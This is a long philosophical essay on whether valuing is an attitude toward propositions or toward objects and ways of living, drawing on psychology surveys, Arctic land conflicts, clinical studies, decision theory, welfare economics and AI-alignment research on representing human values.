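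These definitions are decisions about how to use the word "value", so they contradict Nordby only in appearance, and psychologists do not all make the same decision. *Psychology and Value*, a chapter by Steffen Steinert, reports that most psychologists take values to be abstract motivational goals. Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2022), in *Ecological Values Theory*, list beliefs, goals, rules and norms among the usual characterisations of values. A goal has the direction of fit of a desire, so a psychologist who calls values both beliefs and goals has not taken a side in the philosophers' dispute. Rokeach's definition also allows for Nordby's objects, since it includes beliefs about ways of acting.

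Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi locate values in relationships within an ecosystem, not in people or objects. Their view resembles Nordby's idea that a personal value relates someone directly to her environment. But like Raz's claim, it leaves open what state Ana is in when she values something.

Rokeach's and Schwartz's questionnaires assess values through pencil-and-paper tasks. The last column below adapts each format to Ana, with invented items.

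| Questionnaire | What people read | What they do | An item for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach Value Survey | Two lists of 18 words or phrases, such as "freedom" and "honest" | Rank each list by importance as guiding principles in their lives | "Small-town life", as one entry in a list |
| Schwartz Value Survey | Words with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)" | Rate each as a guiding principle, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance" | "Small-town life (living among people who know one another)" |
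| Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire | Short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be creative | Say how much the person described is like them | "It is important to her to live in a small town. She likes knowing her neighbours." |

Each of Ana's answers amounts to a statement about herself, such as that small-town life is of supreme importance in her life or that she is very like the woman in the portrait. Such statements can be true or false even if the state they report is not a belief, as with "I am in pain", so her answers cannot show that values are beliefs.

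### What a score can show

If a thousand people rated Ana's item honestly, researchers could learn whether older people give small-town life more importance than younger people do, whether high scorers are less likely to move to a city, and what people rank below small-town life. These findings would be useful, and they would not depend on any theory of what valuing is.

The scores would be much weaker evidence of attachment. The words "important to me" should exclude someone who admires small-town life from a distance, but they would not exclude Ana's cousin, who chose her town from a list and might sincerely say that living there is very important to her. Kubala's Rafael would give football a low rating while planning his week around it. Barak, deeply depressed, might still give his partnership the highest rating available. The portraits come closer to attachment because they often mention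 what someone likes or does as well as what she finds important, but a single answer does not show which of these the respondent had in mind.

Self-reports may also miss some effects of values. According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), some values affect how people feel about a choice separately from how they assess it, and a value can influence a choice without being an explicit part of the decision. It would help to also ask Ana what she misses when she is away, what news she follows and what she has given up to stay. Her friends could answer the same questions about her.

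Another difficulty is that Schwartz's items are so general. None of them mentions small towns, and Ana's attachment might show up as a high score for security, tradition or loyalty to friends, or not at all. Even people with the same general value in mind may act differently depending on what they think it involves. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments in which participants divided points between members of groups created for the research. They divided the points more equally after thinking about a typical example of equality than after thinking about an unusual example or merely having equality brought to mind. A high score for "equality" therefore does not show which activities a person connects with it, which matters because Nordby's personal values are activities.

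### Testing what people take the object to be

None of these experiments or questionnaires tests whether people treat valuing as a relation to an object or to a proposition. Knobe and Roedder's participants judged whether George valued "racial equality". They could have given the same answer whether or not they took this phrase as short for "that people of all races be equal".

A better experiment could tell participants that Ana and her neighbour Per both value living in a small town, and ask whether the two value the same thing. If what Ana values is the proposition that *Ana* lives in a small town, then Per, who cares about where *Per* lives, values something else. A second group would read that Ana believes she will live to ninety and that Per believes he will, and would say whether the two believe the same thing. A third group would judge whether two people who each want to live in a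 small town want the same thing.

If people answered "the same thing" much more often for valuing than for believing, that would suggest they don't treat the object of valuing as a proposition about the person who has the value. The comparison with wanting is needed because English reports of wanting, like those of valuing, have no that-clause. If people gave the same answers for wanting and valuing, that would fit Lewis's view that both relate a person to a property she would have herself.

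This test would not work for objects such as forests, because two people who want a forest to remain standing want the same proposition to be true. Here the researchers could separately vary Marit's attachment to a forest and her wishes about it. In some versions of her story, she would be attached to the forest, going there often and missing it when she is away. In others, she would be indifferent to it. In both, she would either want the forest to remain standing, for no further purpose, or have no such wish. Participants would rate whether she values the forest. If people think of valuing as a propositional attitude of this sort, their ratings should depend on whether she wants the forest to remain standing. If they think of it as an attitude to the forest, her attachment should affect their ratings even when her wishes are the same.

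Kauppinen's point about charity also applies here, since people who read that Marit misses the forest will probably assume that she wants it to survive, even if the story doesn't say so. The researchers would have to ask participants what else they suppose she wants, believes and hopes, and compare those who gave similar answers. They should also choose things that nobody finds morally good or bad, so that George's problem doesn't affect the results. Finally, they should run the study in several languages, so that the results don't depend on how one English verb is used.

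A clear result would bear directly on Nordby's argument, which depends on what people assume when they attribute values to each other. It would matter less to Sinhababu's case for propositions, which does not depend on how people talk.

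## Conflicts over ways of living

Nordby wants his distinction between values and beliefs to explain why people from different cultures so often fail to understand each other. He applies it to two conflicts that Hans-Jørgen Wallin Weihe described in a 2005 essay on Arctic communities.

### The herder and the mine

Weihe had spoken with a reindeer herder in northern Sweden who belonged to the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. Lumber companies were felling the old pines, which carried the lichen his reindeer ate in winter. Other large stretches of land had become national parks and recreation areas for city people from the south, whose winter visits disturbed the animals. Environmental protection also made it hard for him to use the land. Such pressures are common. *Echoes of Sápmi*, the Stockholm Environment Institute's account of a journey north, describes forestry, wind farms,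 mining, tourism and roads competing for land in herding areas.

The other conflict took place at Maarmorilik in western Greenland, where Greenex mined lead and zinc from 1973 to 1990 (Schiedek, Asmund and colleagues, 2009, *Environmental monitoring at the former lead-zinc mine in Maarmorilik, Northwest Greenland*). Weihe writes that pollution made the fish sick and fishing difficult, and that icebreakers made it difficult "and sometimes even impossible" for fishermen and hunters to cross the ice by dog sledge. The mine therefore damaged their way of living without ending it, and in 1975 local hunters blockaded an ore ship in protest. Mining may return to the area. Jørgensen (2026, *Amaroq ser nye muligheder i Maarmorilik*) reports that the Canadian company Amaroq took over two exploration licences around the old mine in 2025 and plans to exploit several smaller deposits.

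Nordby imagines a government official who wants to turn the herder's forest into a park. She and the herder might agree that the pines should be preserved, but he would be thinking of his reindeer and she of an unspoiled landscape for visitors. If neither notices this, each will misjudge what the other believes. Nordby thinks a deeper failure occurs when powerful outsiders try to change how a group lives by giving its members new beliefs. The outsiders assume that people who had the facts would see that adapting was rational. In his view, this treats personal values as mistaken beliefs, which he calls an "oppression of value meaning". The people addressed usually feel that the speaker has crossed "a private line". He adds that interfering with people's values can sometimes be justified, so his complaint is about misunderstanding them.

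But an official could fully understand the herder's attachment and still choose the park, because far more voters are hikers than herders. That would be a conflict of interests, which the stronger side wins, and it need not involve any confusion about values.

An official can also make the opposite mistake of respecting the herder's values but ignoring his evidence. Much of what he says is factual belief, such as that the old pines carry lichen and that winter visitors disturb the herd, and he probably knows more about the subject than she does. She may overlook this evidence if she hears his beliefs only as expressions of a way of life he cherishes. The Greenland fishermen likewise needed someone to test the water as well as respect their preferences. Aarhus University lists four main sources of contamination at the mine, including dust from crushing the ore and from shipping the metal concentrates.

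Weihe's few sentences about the herder don't show which of these things happened. Weihe doesn't report any conversation with an official, and Nordby invented his official. A case report like this is good evidence that the conflict existed and mattered to the herder, but it can't show that a misunderstanding about values caused it, or that such misunderstandings are typical.

### Whether the herder's cousin can value the same thing

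Nordby denies that people can share personal values, because he thinks such values are not relations to representations. Yet he grants that the herder's belief about the pines is, in an obvious sense, only the herder's, and that the official shares it because she believes the same thing. We can say the same about values. If the herder's cousin also values herding reindeer, each has their own attachment to the same activity, just as two people can love the same town.

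Nordby might answer that the herder values his own herding and the cousin values her own. On Lewis's view, both would still be related to the same property, herding reindeer, which each wants to have. This can be a weak kind of sharing. Two runners who both value winning the same race share a value in this sense, though only one can win. Herding seems different because people do much of the work together, and each herder may value doing it with the others. Their value would then be shared in a stronger sense than most beliefs are, since none of them could live that way alone.

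Nordby's own account requires that people can share values in some sense, because he is concerned with groups and the values of a traditional culture. If nobody could share a personal value, the loss of a forest would be many private losses, and the official would have no common value to overlook.

His claim that we can understand someone's value without adopting it is more convincing. He contrasts this with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea that complete understanding is rational agreement. The official can understand that the herder loves his work without wanting to herd reindeer himself. But the same is true of beliefs, since an astronomer can understand a neighbour's belief that the Earth is flat without sharing it.

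### Criticism that doesn't depend on truth

Nordby concludes that personal values are not directly open to rational criticism because they are neither true nor false. This follows only if truth is the only standard an attitude can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes another standard, fittingness, which an attitude meets if its object merits it. For example, amusement is neither true nor false, but it is unfitting when someone is amused by something that isn't funny.

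Fittingness also differs from being useful or morally required. If someone offers Ana a thousand pounds to want a saucer of mud, she has a reason to want it, if she can, but the money doesn't make the mud desirable. Philosophers call such an incentive the wrong kind of reason.

This idea explains the official's mistake better than Nordby's account does. Suppose she tells the herder that guiding tourists pays more and that the law will soon forbid grazing in the forest. Both may be good reasons for him to change jobs, but neither bears on whether herding is worth caring about. If she expects them to change what he values, she is offering the wrong kind of reason. A friend who gave him financial reasons to stop loving his wife would make a similar mistake and cause similar offence, though nobody would say the friend had mistaken love for a belief.

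Other criticisms do bear on the attitude. A man in Stockholm may long for a herder's life because he has no idea how cold, dull and bloody much of it is. Nordby can say that criticism of this badly informed attachment is indirect, because it works by correcting his beliefs about herding. But another man may devote twenty years to winning a quarrel over a fence and have every fact right. When his daughter tells him that the fence isn't worth it, she is criticising the devotion itself, and she may have excellent reasons.

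He may agree with her that the quarrel is silly and still plan his next letter to the council, so she need not be criticising a *belief* that the quarrel matters. It makes little difference here whether things are good because it is fitting to value them or the other way round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of that debate accept that it is fitting to approve of what is good.

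Even so, Nordby is right that we can't argue people out of their values in quite the same way we argue them out of their beliefs. If the official proves that a tourist guide's life is just as worthwhile as the herder's, the herder can agree and still value herding as much as before, because the merits of one activity are not a reason to value another less.

### Herding as an answer to problems

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in Berlin, asks whether whole ways of living work, whereas fittingness concerns one person's attitude. In its description of her book *Critique of Forms of Life*, the publisher Suhrkamp summarises the outlook she opposes, in which the liberal state treats ways of living either as preferences "beyond further scrutiny" or as unassailable matters of personal identity. Nordby's view is close to that outlook, since he calls personal values preferences and says they are part of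 who people are.

In *Précis*, a summary of her theory of progress, Jaeggi (2025) describes a form of life as a set of connected social practices that solves problems, including problems that earlier practices helped to create. Her example is a farming society in which a drought causes a famine. The lack of food is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still fails to build storehouses, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. Jaeggi would criticise such a society for its inability to learn, which doesn't require comparing it with an ideal way of living. Even a society that solves a particular problem may do badly by her standard if it has not "learned to learn".

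Suppose that in some winters ice seals off the lichen on the ground, and the herders move their animals into the old forest, where lichen hangs from the trees. This solves a first-order problem. Now suppose the herds grow too large for the forest and animals starve every winter, but nobody in the community may raise the subject. Both an outsider and a herder who loved their way of life could criticise this with good reasons.

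In Weihe's cases, however, the trouble came from outside. Lumber companies cut down what the herder had relied on as a solution. Jaeggi accepts that external pressure can throw a form of life into crisis, but it is often hard to tell where a problem comes from. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of opioid addiction in the rural United States. The cause may be something wrong with rural life, a drug industry that made victims of rural communities, or bad public policy. The cause seems clearer in Greenland, because people there had not forgotten how to fish, so criticism belongs more naturally with the mine and those who allowed it to pollute. Even there some learning took place, since the amount of metal escaping from all four sources fell considerably during the mining years, according to Aarhus University.

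This theory does not support an official who considers herding backward. Jaeggi rejects the idea that all societies develop along a single path, with some ahead of others. Her standard also applies to the official's own society, which may be unable to learn from what its forestry does to other people.

The theory is less helpful when people disagree about what counts as a problem. A herder sees a quiet forest in January as good pasture, while a tourist board sees it as a wasted opportunity. Jaeggi herself says that people's expectations, which come from their social order, shape what they perceive as a crisis. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says she still gives reasons to think such disputes are about something objective. Perhaps they are, but the herder and the tourist board would have to settle a lot about what land is for before they could agree on whether herding works.

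Jaeggi's criticism also applies to practices, while Nordby's claim is about a person's attitude. An old craftsman's love of his craft may be entirely fitting even if the craft is failing in every respect. Jaeggi gives good reasons to think that people can argue rationally about how to live, but the argument from fittingness more directly supports the claim that someone's valuing can itself be at fault.

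### Asking patients what matters

Doctors and nurses often have to find out what someone values before they can help. *Ethical reflection* (Björk, 2025) reports that practitioners of palliative care, which tries to relieve suffering in serious illness, pride themselves on discovering what patients really want. Some recommend asking "What is important to you?" because the answer may not be clear even to the patient.

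Björk's example is Mr B, a man with advanced prostate cancer, whose case is based on clinical experience but altered to protect confidentiality. Mr B has repeatedly asked for full knowledge of his situation, including what his death may be like. When the team sits down with him, he says that he wants no more information and that nobody should raise the matter again. Perhaps he never cared much about being prepared, or perhaps he still does but is too frightened that day, and the team could not find out which by learning more about cancer. Björk concludes that the approach most in keeping with palliative care is to take time, talk skilfully and try to get the information across without forcing it.

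More systematic evidence comes from people with a left ventricular assist device, a pump that surgeons implant to support a failing heart. In *When I do have some time, rather than spend it polishing silver*, Bechthold, McIlvennan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 such patients from one clinic in the southeastern United States, for 49 minutes on average. They asked open questions about what mattered to the patients, whom the patients discussed it with and how it affected their decisions, then sorted the answers into themes.

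The patients named people, activities and principles, as well as things that fit none of these categories. They described relationships, health and life itself as especially meaningful, and faith was important to many. Patients also mentioned work and hobbies. One woman said she and her caregiver often talked about "values, morals, ethics, honor". Some said the operation had changed their priorities. A 49-year-old woman, for example, had once put her career first but now put her family and her own well-being above it. Others said their values had stayed the same or grown stronger.

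An earlier study, *Understanding What Is Most Important to Individuals with Multiple Chronic Conditions* (Lim, Berry and colleagues, 2017), found a similar mixture. The researchers visited 31 patients at home, all with diabetes and at least two other conditions from a list that included depression and heart disease. Before each visit, the patient received an instant camera and took up to ten photographs of what was most important to their well-being and health. The researchers sorted the answers into six groups, which only partly match what Nordby means by personal values.

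| Group | What one patient named | Is it a personal value in Nordby's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Telling the truth, as his parents had taught him | Probably not; he would call it a general value |
| Relationships | His four grandchildren | Only if he means living among them or spending time with them |
| Emotions | Feeling at the end of a day that he has met his goals | Only as part of how he likes to spend his days |
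| Activities | Running a weekly food programme for homeless people | Yes |
| Abilities | Keeping her mind active | Doubtful, though the word puzzles she does for this purpose would count |
| Possessions | A 1955 Chevrolet | Only if he means driving it or showing it |

Patients rarely mentioned one value on its own. One woman, who had sewn clothes for her great-grandsons that week, valued both sewing and her family.

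These answers are weak evidence about whether valuing has a proposition as its object, because Bechthold and colleagues defined values as who or what matters most, and a question in those terms encourages people to answer with a noun. Patients also said things that fit propositionalism. For example, a 44-year-old father with a new baby said he wanted to be here for his family, which is a desire about how things will be.

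In one interview, a 69-year-old man with a heart pump who had given up beer, wine and smoking said, "If I wanna live, I have to sacrifice something." He was criticizing some of his attachments because they conflicted with his attachment to living. This seems rational and direct, and he didn't have to think of drinking beer as a false belief. How someone resolves a conflict can also depend on the occasion. Lim and colleagues describe a man who avoided lifting heavy things because of his back but loaded boxes at his sister's house because helping her was important to him.

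Neither study can show how common any of this is among patients in general. Bechthold and colleagues met their patients only after the operation, so the reported changes in values rely on the patients' memory. They also note that patients tend to leave out values they think are irrelevant to their health care.

### When the way of living is gone

Nordby thinks that destroying a group's way of living literally undermines their values, and so a part of themselves, whereas correcting someone's belief about the time of day leaves the person much as before. But this compares an important value with a trivial belief. A man who learns at forty that the man who raised him is not his biological father has only had a belief corrected, yet it may change how he sees his whole life. Another man may barely notice when a café he liked closes. Losing a belief can affect someone's identity as deeply as losing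 a value, depending on which belief or value it is.

The word "literally" makes sense if a personal value is a relation to the environment, since the relation can't outlast the environment. But this view has an odd consequence in the Greenland case, where icebreakers made sledging impossible only some of the time. If valuing sledging required ice to sledge on, the hunters would have stopped valuing it whenever a ship broke the ice and started again when the sea refroze. It is much more plausible that they valued it throughout, and that this is why they were angry enough to blockade a ship.

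Suppose the last of the herder's forest has been cut down and he now works in a warehouse in the city. Years later he still grieves for the herd. His grief doesn't prove that he still values herding, because he might be grieving for his income or his standing among his neighbours. We could ask whether an equally respected and better-paid job would console him, whether he follows news of the remaining herds, and whether he would return to herding if the forest grew back. If he would return and the job wouldn't console him, then he still values herding. A brief sadness when the trees came down would show only that he had valued it until then.

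Bechthold and colleagues interviewed a 45-year-old patient who could no longer kayak down white-water rivers with his friends. He said he "used to be an outdoorsman", and that it upset him to know he couldn't go, though he tried not to think about it. Lim and colleagues met a long-haul truck driver who had to retire early because US rules did not allow him a commercial licence once he needed insulin. He still called himself a truck driver, and most of his friends were still on the road. Both men had lost a way of living that they apparently still cared about, though each also missed his friends.

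If even one person goes on valuing an activity that he can never take up again, then destroying a way of living does not by itself destroy the value. The kayaker's few sentences suggest that he still values kayaking, but a longer interview might show that he misses the company and not the river.

Nordby could make the weaker claim that people who lose a way of living can no longer live by their values. This is true, and the loss is bad enough to explain why officials should hesitate. Their values may also fade as a result. After ten years the herder might find that he rarely thinks about reindeer, and his grandchildren, who have never herded, might not come to care about herding at all. If the forest recovered within a few years, he could take up herding again, but after fifty years there might be nobody left who wanted to.

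## Writing down what an agent cares about

An official who must weigh a herder's loss against the hikers' gain needs a more exact statement of what they care about than "he values herding" or "they value the view". Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, offers one by describing a person with two sets of numbers, one for how likely she thinks things are and one for how much she wants them. If the second set recorded everything about what Ana values, and its numbers were assigned to propositions, propositionalism would have strong support.

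### Desirability as an average

Leonard Savage's version of the theory gives probabilities to states of the world, such as rain, and utilities to outcomes, such as getting wet. An act, such as leaving the umbrella at home, links each state to an outcome. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a simpler arrangement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which gives both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. Acts are propositions too, so "I take the umbrella" has both. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives one reason to prefer Jeffrey's version, which is that Savage's requires people to have preferences about acts nobody could perform, such as making a nuclear attack depend on the toss of a coin.

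Suppose a proposition A could be true in several ways that exclude one another, w₁, w₂ and so on. Its desirability is then

des(A) = P(w₁ | A) × des(w₁) + P(w₂ | A) × des(w₂) + …

where P(w₁ | A) is the probability of w₁ if A is true. So the desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, and the likelier ways count for more.

"Desirability" here means how desirable the person finds something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the standard theory sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A man who devotes twenty years to a quarrel over a fence could therefore meet the theory's requirements perfectly.

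Ana and Ben are each choosing between a small town and the city. Ana cares a lot about living in a small town and a little about rent, while Ben cares only about rent.

| What happens | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Town, cheap rent | 10 | 10 |
| Town, dear rent | 8 | 3 |
| City, cheap rent | 5 | 10 |
| City, dear rent | 3 | 3 |

They agree that the rent has a probability of 0.8 of being cheap in the town and 0.1 in the city.

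| | Living in the town | Living in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2 |
| Ben | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 |

Ana and Ben both choose the town, and both want it to be the case that they live there. A propositionalist can use the ratings in the first table to distinguish Ana, who values small-town life, from Ben, who wants a cheap flat, even though this desire is common to both. If rents had a 0.5 probability of being cheap in each place, Ana would still prefer the town, by 9 to 4, while Ben would rate both places at 6.5 and be indifferent. No change in rents could change Ana's preference, because she rates an expensive town above a cheap city.

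The best reply available to a propositionalist such as Sinhababu is that finer propositions often distinguish two people when a single desire does not. The same method works for the Ana who wanted to live in a small town because of her aunt's allowance. We only have to ask how she rates living there without the money.

### What the ratings don't settle

A proposition's high desirability for someone does not by itself show that they value what it describes. Suppose Ana has applied for a house in the town and a flat in the city, will take whichever she gets, and thinks the two equally likely. Cheap rent is worth only two points to her wherever she lives. Yet by Jeffrey's formula, "my rent will be cheap" has a desirability of about 9.4 for her and "my rent will be high" only 3.9. The gap is so large because cheap rent would be a sign that she had got the house, which she prefers. Desirability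 behaves like the welcomeness of news, as the title of one section of Jeffrey's book, "Preference between News Items", suggests. To find out what Ana cares about, we have to compare propositions that differ in only one respect.

Preferences can also leave open how much of a person's attitude is belief and how much is desire. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes his proof of when someone's preferences among propositions can come from a probability and a desirability that fit Jeffrey's formula. If A is better than B and they exclude each other, "A or B" must fall between them. Preferences must also be continuous and "impartial", which roughly means that a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable gives the same answer whichever third proposition we use in it. But more than one pair of probabilities and desirabilities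 may fit. These two sets of numbers for Ana give the same order of preference among all the propositions we can build from the four possibilities:

| | Probability (first set) | Rating (first set) | Probability (second set) | Rating (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, cheap rent | 0.400 | 10 | 0.544 | 7.4 |
| Town, dear rent | 0.100 | 8 | 0.116 | 6.9 |
| City, cheap rent | 0.050 | 5 | 0.043 | 5.8 |
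| City, dear rent | 0.450 | 3 | 0.297 | 4.5 |

In the first set, Ana thinks she has an even chance of getting the house. In the second, she puts her chance at 66 per cent and cares less about the difference between town and city. Her preferences fit both descriptions, so we would need other evidence to choose between them, such as what she says about her chances. We therefore can't always infer someone's desires from her preferences alone, though this doesn't make believing and desiring the same state.

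The formula also doesn't show that the objects of desire must be propositions. Ana's ratings are about where *she* lives, so Lewis would assign them to properties she might have, and the sums would come out the same. Bolker deliberately leaves open what kind of thing the preferences compare, but the items must be able to exclude one another, combine by "or" and have probabilities. "That I herd reindeer next year" has a probability, but herding reindeer and forests do not. Marit's forest can enter such a table only through things that might happen to it, and an objectualist would expect this restriction to cause trouble.

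### Cal

Cal gives every proposition the same rating as Ana, however finely we divide propositions. He would pay as much as her to live in the town and would vote as she does to save its school. But if a flood destroyed the town, Ana would grieve, while Cal would feel no loss and turn to the next best place on his list. In this he is like Ana's cousin, who chose her town by comparing several. The cousin, however, would leave for somewhere slightly better, while Cal would leave only if Ana would.

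A propositionalist may doubt that Cal is possible, because some propositions are about grief. Suppose Ana would rather grieve for the town than feel nothing, and rates these outcomes 2 and 1. She thinks she is 95 per cent likely to grieve, so the loss of the town has a desirability of 1.95 for her. Cal rates the two outcomes the same way, but if he knows himself well, he thinks he is only 5 per cent likely to grieve, so the loss has a desirability of 1.05 for him. Ana and Cal therefore rate the loss differently. Their ratings can match on every proposition only if Cal wrongly expects to grieve, or if neither of them minds whether they would.

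So if Cal knows himself, he probably differs from Ana in at least one belief: he believes he wouldn't grieve. This difference does little to explain what valuing is, because his belief is about what he lacks, just as a patient's belief that she has no fever is about her temperature, and giving him Ana's belief would only make him wrong about himself.

Cal's lack of attachment makes no difference to his choices as long as his ratings stay the same, but it may affect whether they do. When friends in the capital make fun of small towns, Ana's attachment gives her a reason to resist, while Cal has only his ratings. Attachment may also affect what they know when they choose, because people don't fully control what they notice. Ana is more likely than Cal to notice when someone on a train mentions plans to close the school.

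Whether this difference matters to welfare depends on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when people get what they prefer, the flood harms Ana and Cal equally. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes desires that involve genuine attraction from merely behavioural ones, and thinks that only the first kind affect well-being. On his view, Cal may lose very little. Heathwood's view seems closer to the truth, because a relief fund that could comfort only one of them would have good reason to choose Ana, even though Cal would have paid just as much to prevent the flood.

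Scheffler, Kubala and the defenders of the sentiment account would all deny that Cal values living in the town, because he lacks the emotions they think valuing requires. The table of ratings records all his preferences, but we can't tell from the table whether he values anything in it.

### True preferences in welfare economics

Economists usually count people as better off when they get more of what they prefer. For this to work, preferences must, among other things, be transitive, so that someone who prefers the town to the city and the city to the farm also prefers the town to the farm. They must also be stable and not depend on how the options are presented. Real preferences often don't meet these conditions, so behavioural welfare economists try to "purify" them by working out what people would prefer without the influences that distort their choices. Jahn and Beck argue that most of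 this work assumes a layer-account, on which valuing is an inner state that lies behind what people do.

Suppose Ana is living in the capital again. Her lease renews automatically every year unless she objects, and she doesn't object. If her landlord asked her to choose whether to stay, she would move home. At least one of these choices must be a poor guide to what she values.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden say that economists who try to purify such choices assume an "inner rational agent" with orderly preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They object that psychology doesn't support this picture. Johanna Thoma replies that the economists don't need it, because people form preferences from more basic desires. If Ana's desires add up in only one acceptable way, her preferences will be orderly and the economist can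 use them to measure her welfare. If her desires are vague, they may add up in several ways, and something as trivial as the wording of a lease may determine which. The economist may then have to accept an incomplete measure.

Jahn and Beck think Thoma's reply still assumes a layer-account, since some process has to turn one set of inner states into another. Their argument is stronger against the inner rational agent than against Thoma. An economist could describe Ana's preferences as the sum of several desires without claiming that anything in her head adds them up, just as Jeffrey's formula may fit her although she has never done the calculation. Jahn and Beck consider such a reading, but doubt that it makes sense to add up dispositions that belong to a whole person.

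A surface-account, on which valuing something is just having enough of the right dispositions, would change what counts as evidence. The economist would treat Ana's failure to object as one disposition among many, alongside her homesickness, the news she follows and the reasons she weighs when she makes plans. She would no longer ask which hidden preference the lease had distorted. If most of Ana's dispositions fit someone who values small-town life, her failure to object is the exception. Jahn and Beck suggest that purifying Ana's preferences would then mean asking what she would choose if her choices fitted the rest of the pattern. They adapt this idea from Daniel Hausman, who thinks economists should ask what people would value if they were more coherent.

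If half of Ana's dispositions favour the town and half favour the capital, then on a surface-account the economist may have no measure of which home is better for her, but a layer theorist can keep looking for one.

The surface approach has an advantage in Cal's case. An economist who used it would look at the whole pattern and see that the emotional part was missing. If she looked only at his choices, however carefully she purified them, she would treat him exactly like Ana. But the approach could go badly wrong with depressed people. If researchers surveyed patients like Barak and relied on their present dispositions, they might conclude that these patients would lose almost nothing if their marriages ended.

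### What AI researchers count as a value

People working on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, also have to write those values down in some form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual method, in which a system infers a person's preferences from her choices and then tries to satisfy them. The method commonly assumes that she chooses an option c with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and Jeffrey's desirabilities serve as the utilities, Ana would choose the city about two times in a thousand and Ben about seven. A system that only watched them choose at present rents would learn very little about how they differ. If rents were equal, it would learn quickly, because Ben would choose the city half the time and Ana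 still hardly ever.

Many systems also represent what someone wants as a sum of rewards, one for each moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a sum can't easily express a wish that extends over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. This limitation is serious for ways of living. Ana may value spending ten years in one small town but not a year in each of ten, even though both contain the same number of days of small-town life.

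Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that people construct preferences from values, meaning evaluative concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. A person evaluates her options under several of these concepts, combines the results if she can, and then decides. Someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find no common scale for the two. Jeffrey's followers can allow for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists accept gaps in a person's preferences if she could fill them in without becoming irrational. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the object of a value is a quality, such as freedom, that many options could have. This fits Nordby's general values better than his liking for skiing.

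*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman 2024), from the Meaning Alignment Institute, defines a value as a set of things someone attends to when choosing, where she considers attending to them part of living well and not merely useful. Under this definition, "honesty" can cover several values. One person attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how her listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself.

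In one study, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about three divisive questions, one of them about abortion, and summarised each person's value on a card. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the participants attend to what their cards describe when they make real choices.

Ana's card might list chances to talk with a neighbour and changes in the river. Such objects are close to Nordby's ways of living, and Cal might well overlook them. However, the definition requires a person to *consider* her way of attending to be part of living well, which seems to be a belief about value. Kubala's Rafael, who notices every detail of a match but thinks football worthless, might therefore not qualify.

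Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that neither preferences nor written principles such as "be helpful" have enough structure. A ranking can't record that someone values honesty *because* it makes trust possible, unless it covers an impractical number of possibilities. Finer propositions did distinguish Ana from Ben, but with twenty yes-or-no features instead of two, a full table would need over a million ratings. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models that exclude addictions and passing fads but leave open what any particular person values. They do not settle on one kind of object, and they admit that the work is still mostly theoretical.

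Few researchers have followed them so far. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent did not define values and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. The second figure is high partly because they chose only papers that cited influential work on training AI with human feedback. In much of this literature, the object of a value is in practice whichever of two AI-generated answers a rater picks.

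*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the values of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It contains 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task puts two values in conflict without saying so, and the values come from 28 psychological inventories. A language model scored what each agent attended to, how it interpreted the evidence and what it did. On one inventory of everyday values, family loyalty had the highest average score across 14 AI models (7.54) and privacy had the lowest (3.59).

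Here, the object of a value is a general quality such as privacy, and an agent has the value if it favours that quality when it conflicts with another. Dong and colleagues describe values as "trans-situational motivational preferences", but their results cast doubt on how stable the scores are. They tested three of the models with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 74 per cent of 93 comparisons, a model's score for a value differed by more than a point between harnesses. They conclude that an agent's values depend on the model and harness together, which is reasonable if the agent is the whole system. The scoring doesn't cover feelings, so an agent like Cal could score as well as one like Ana.
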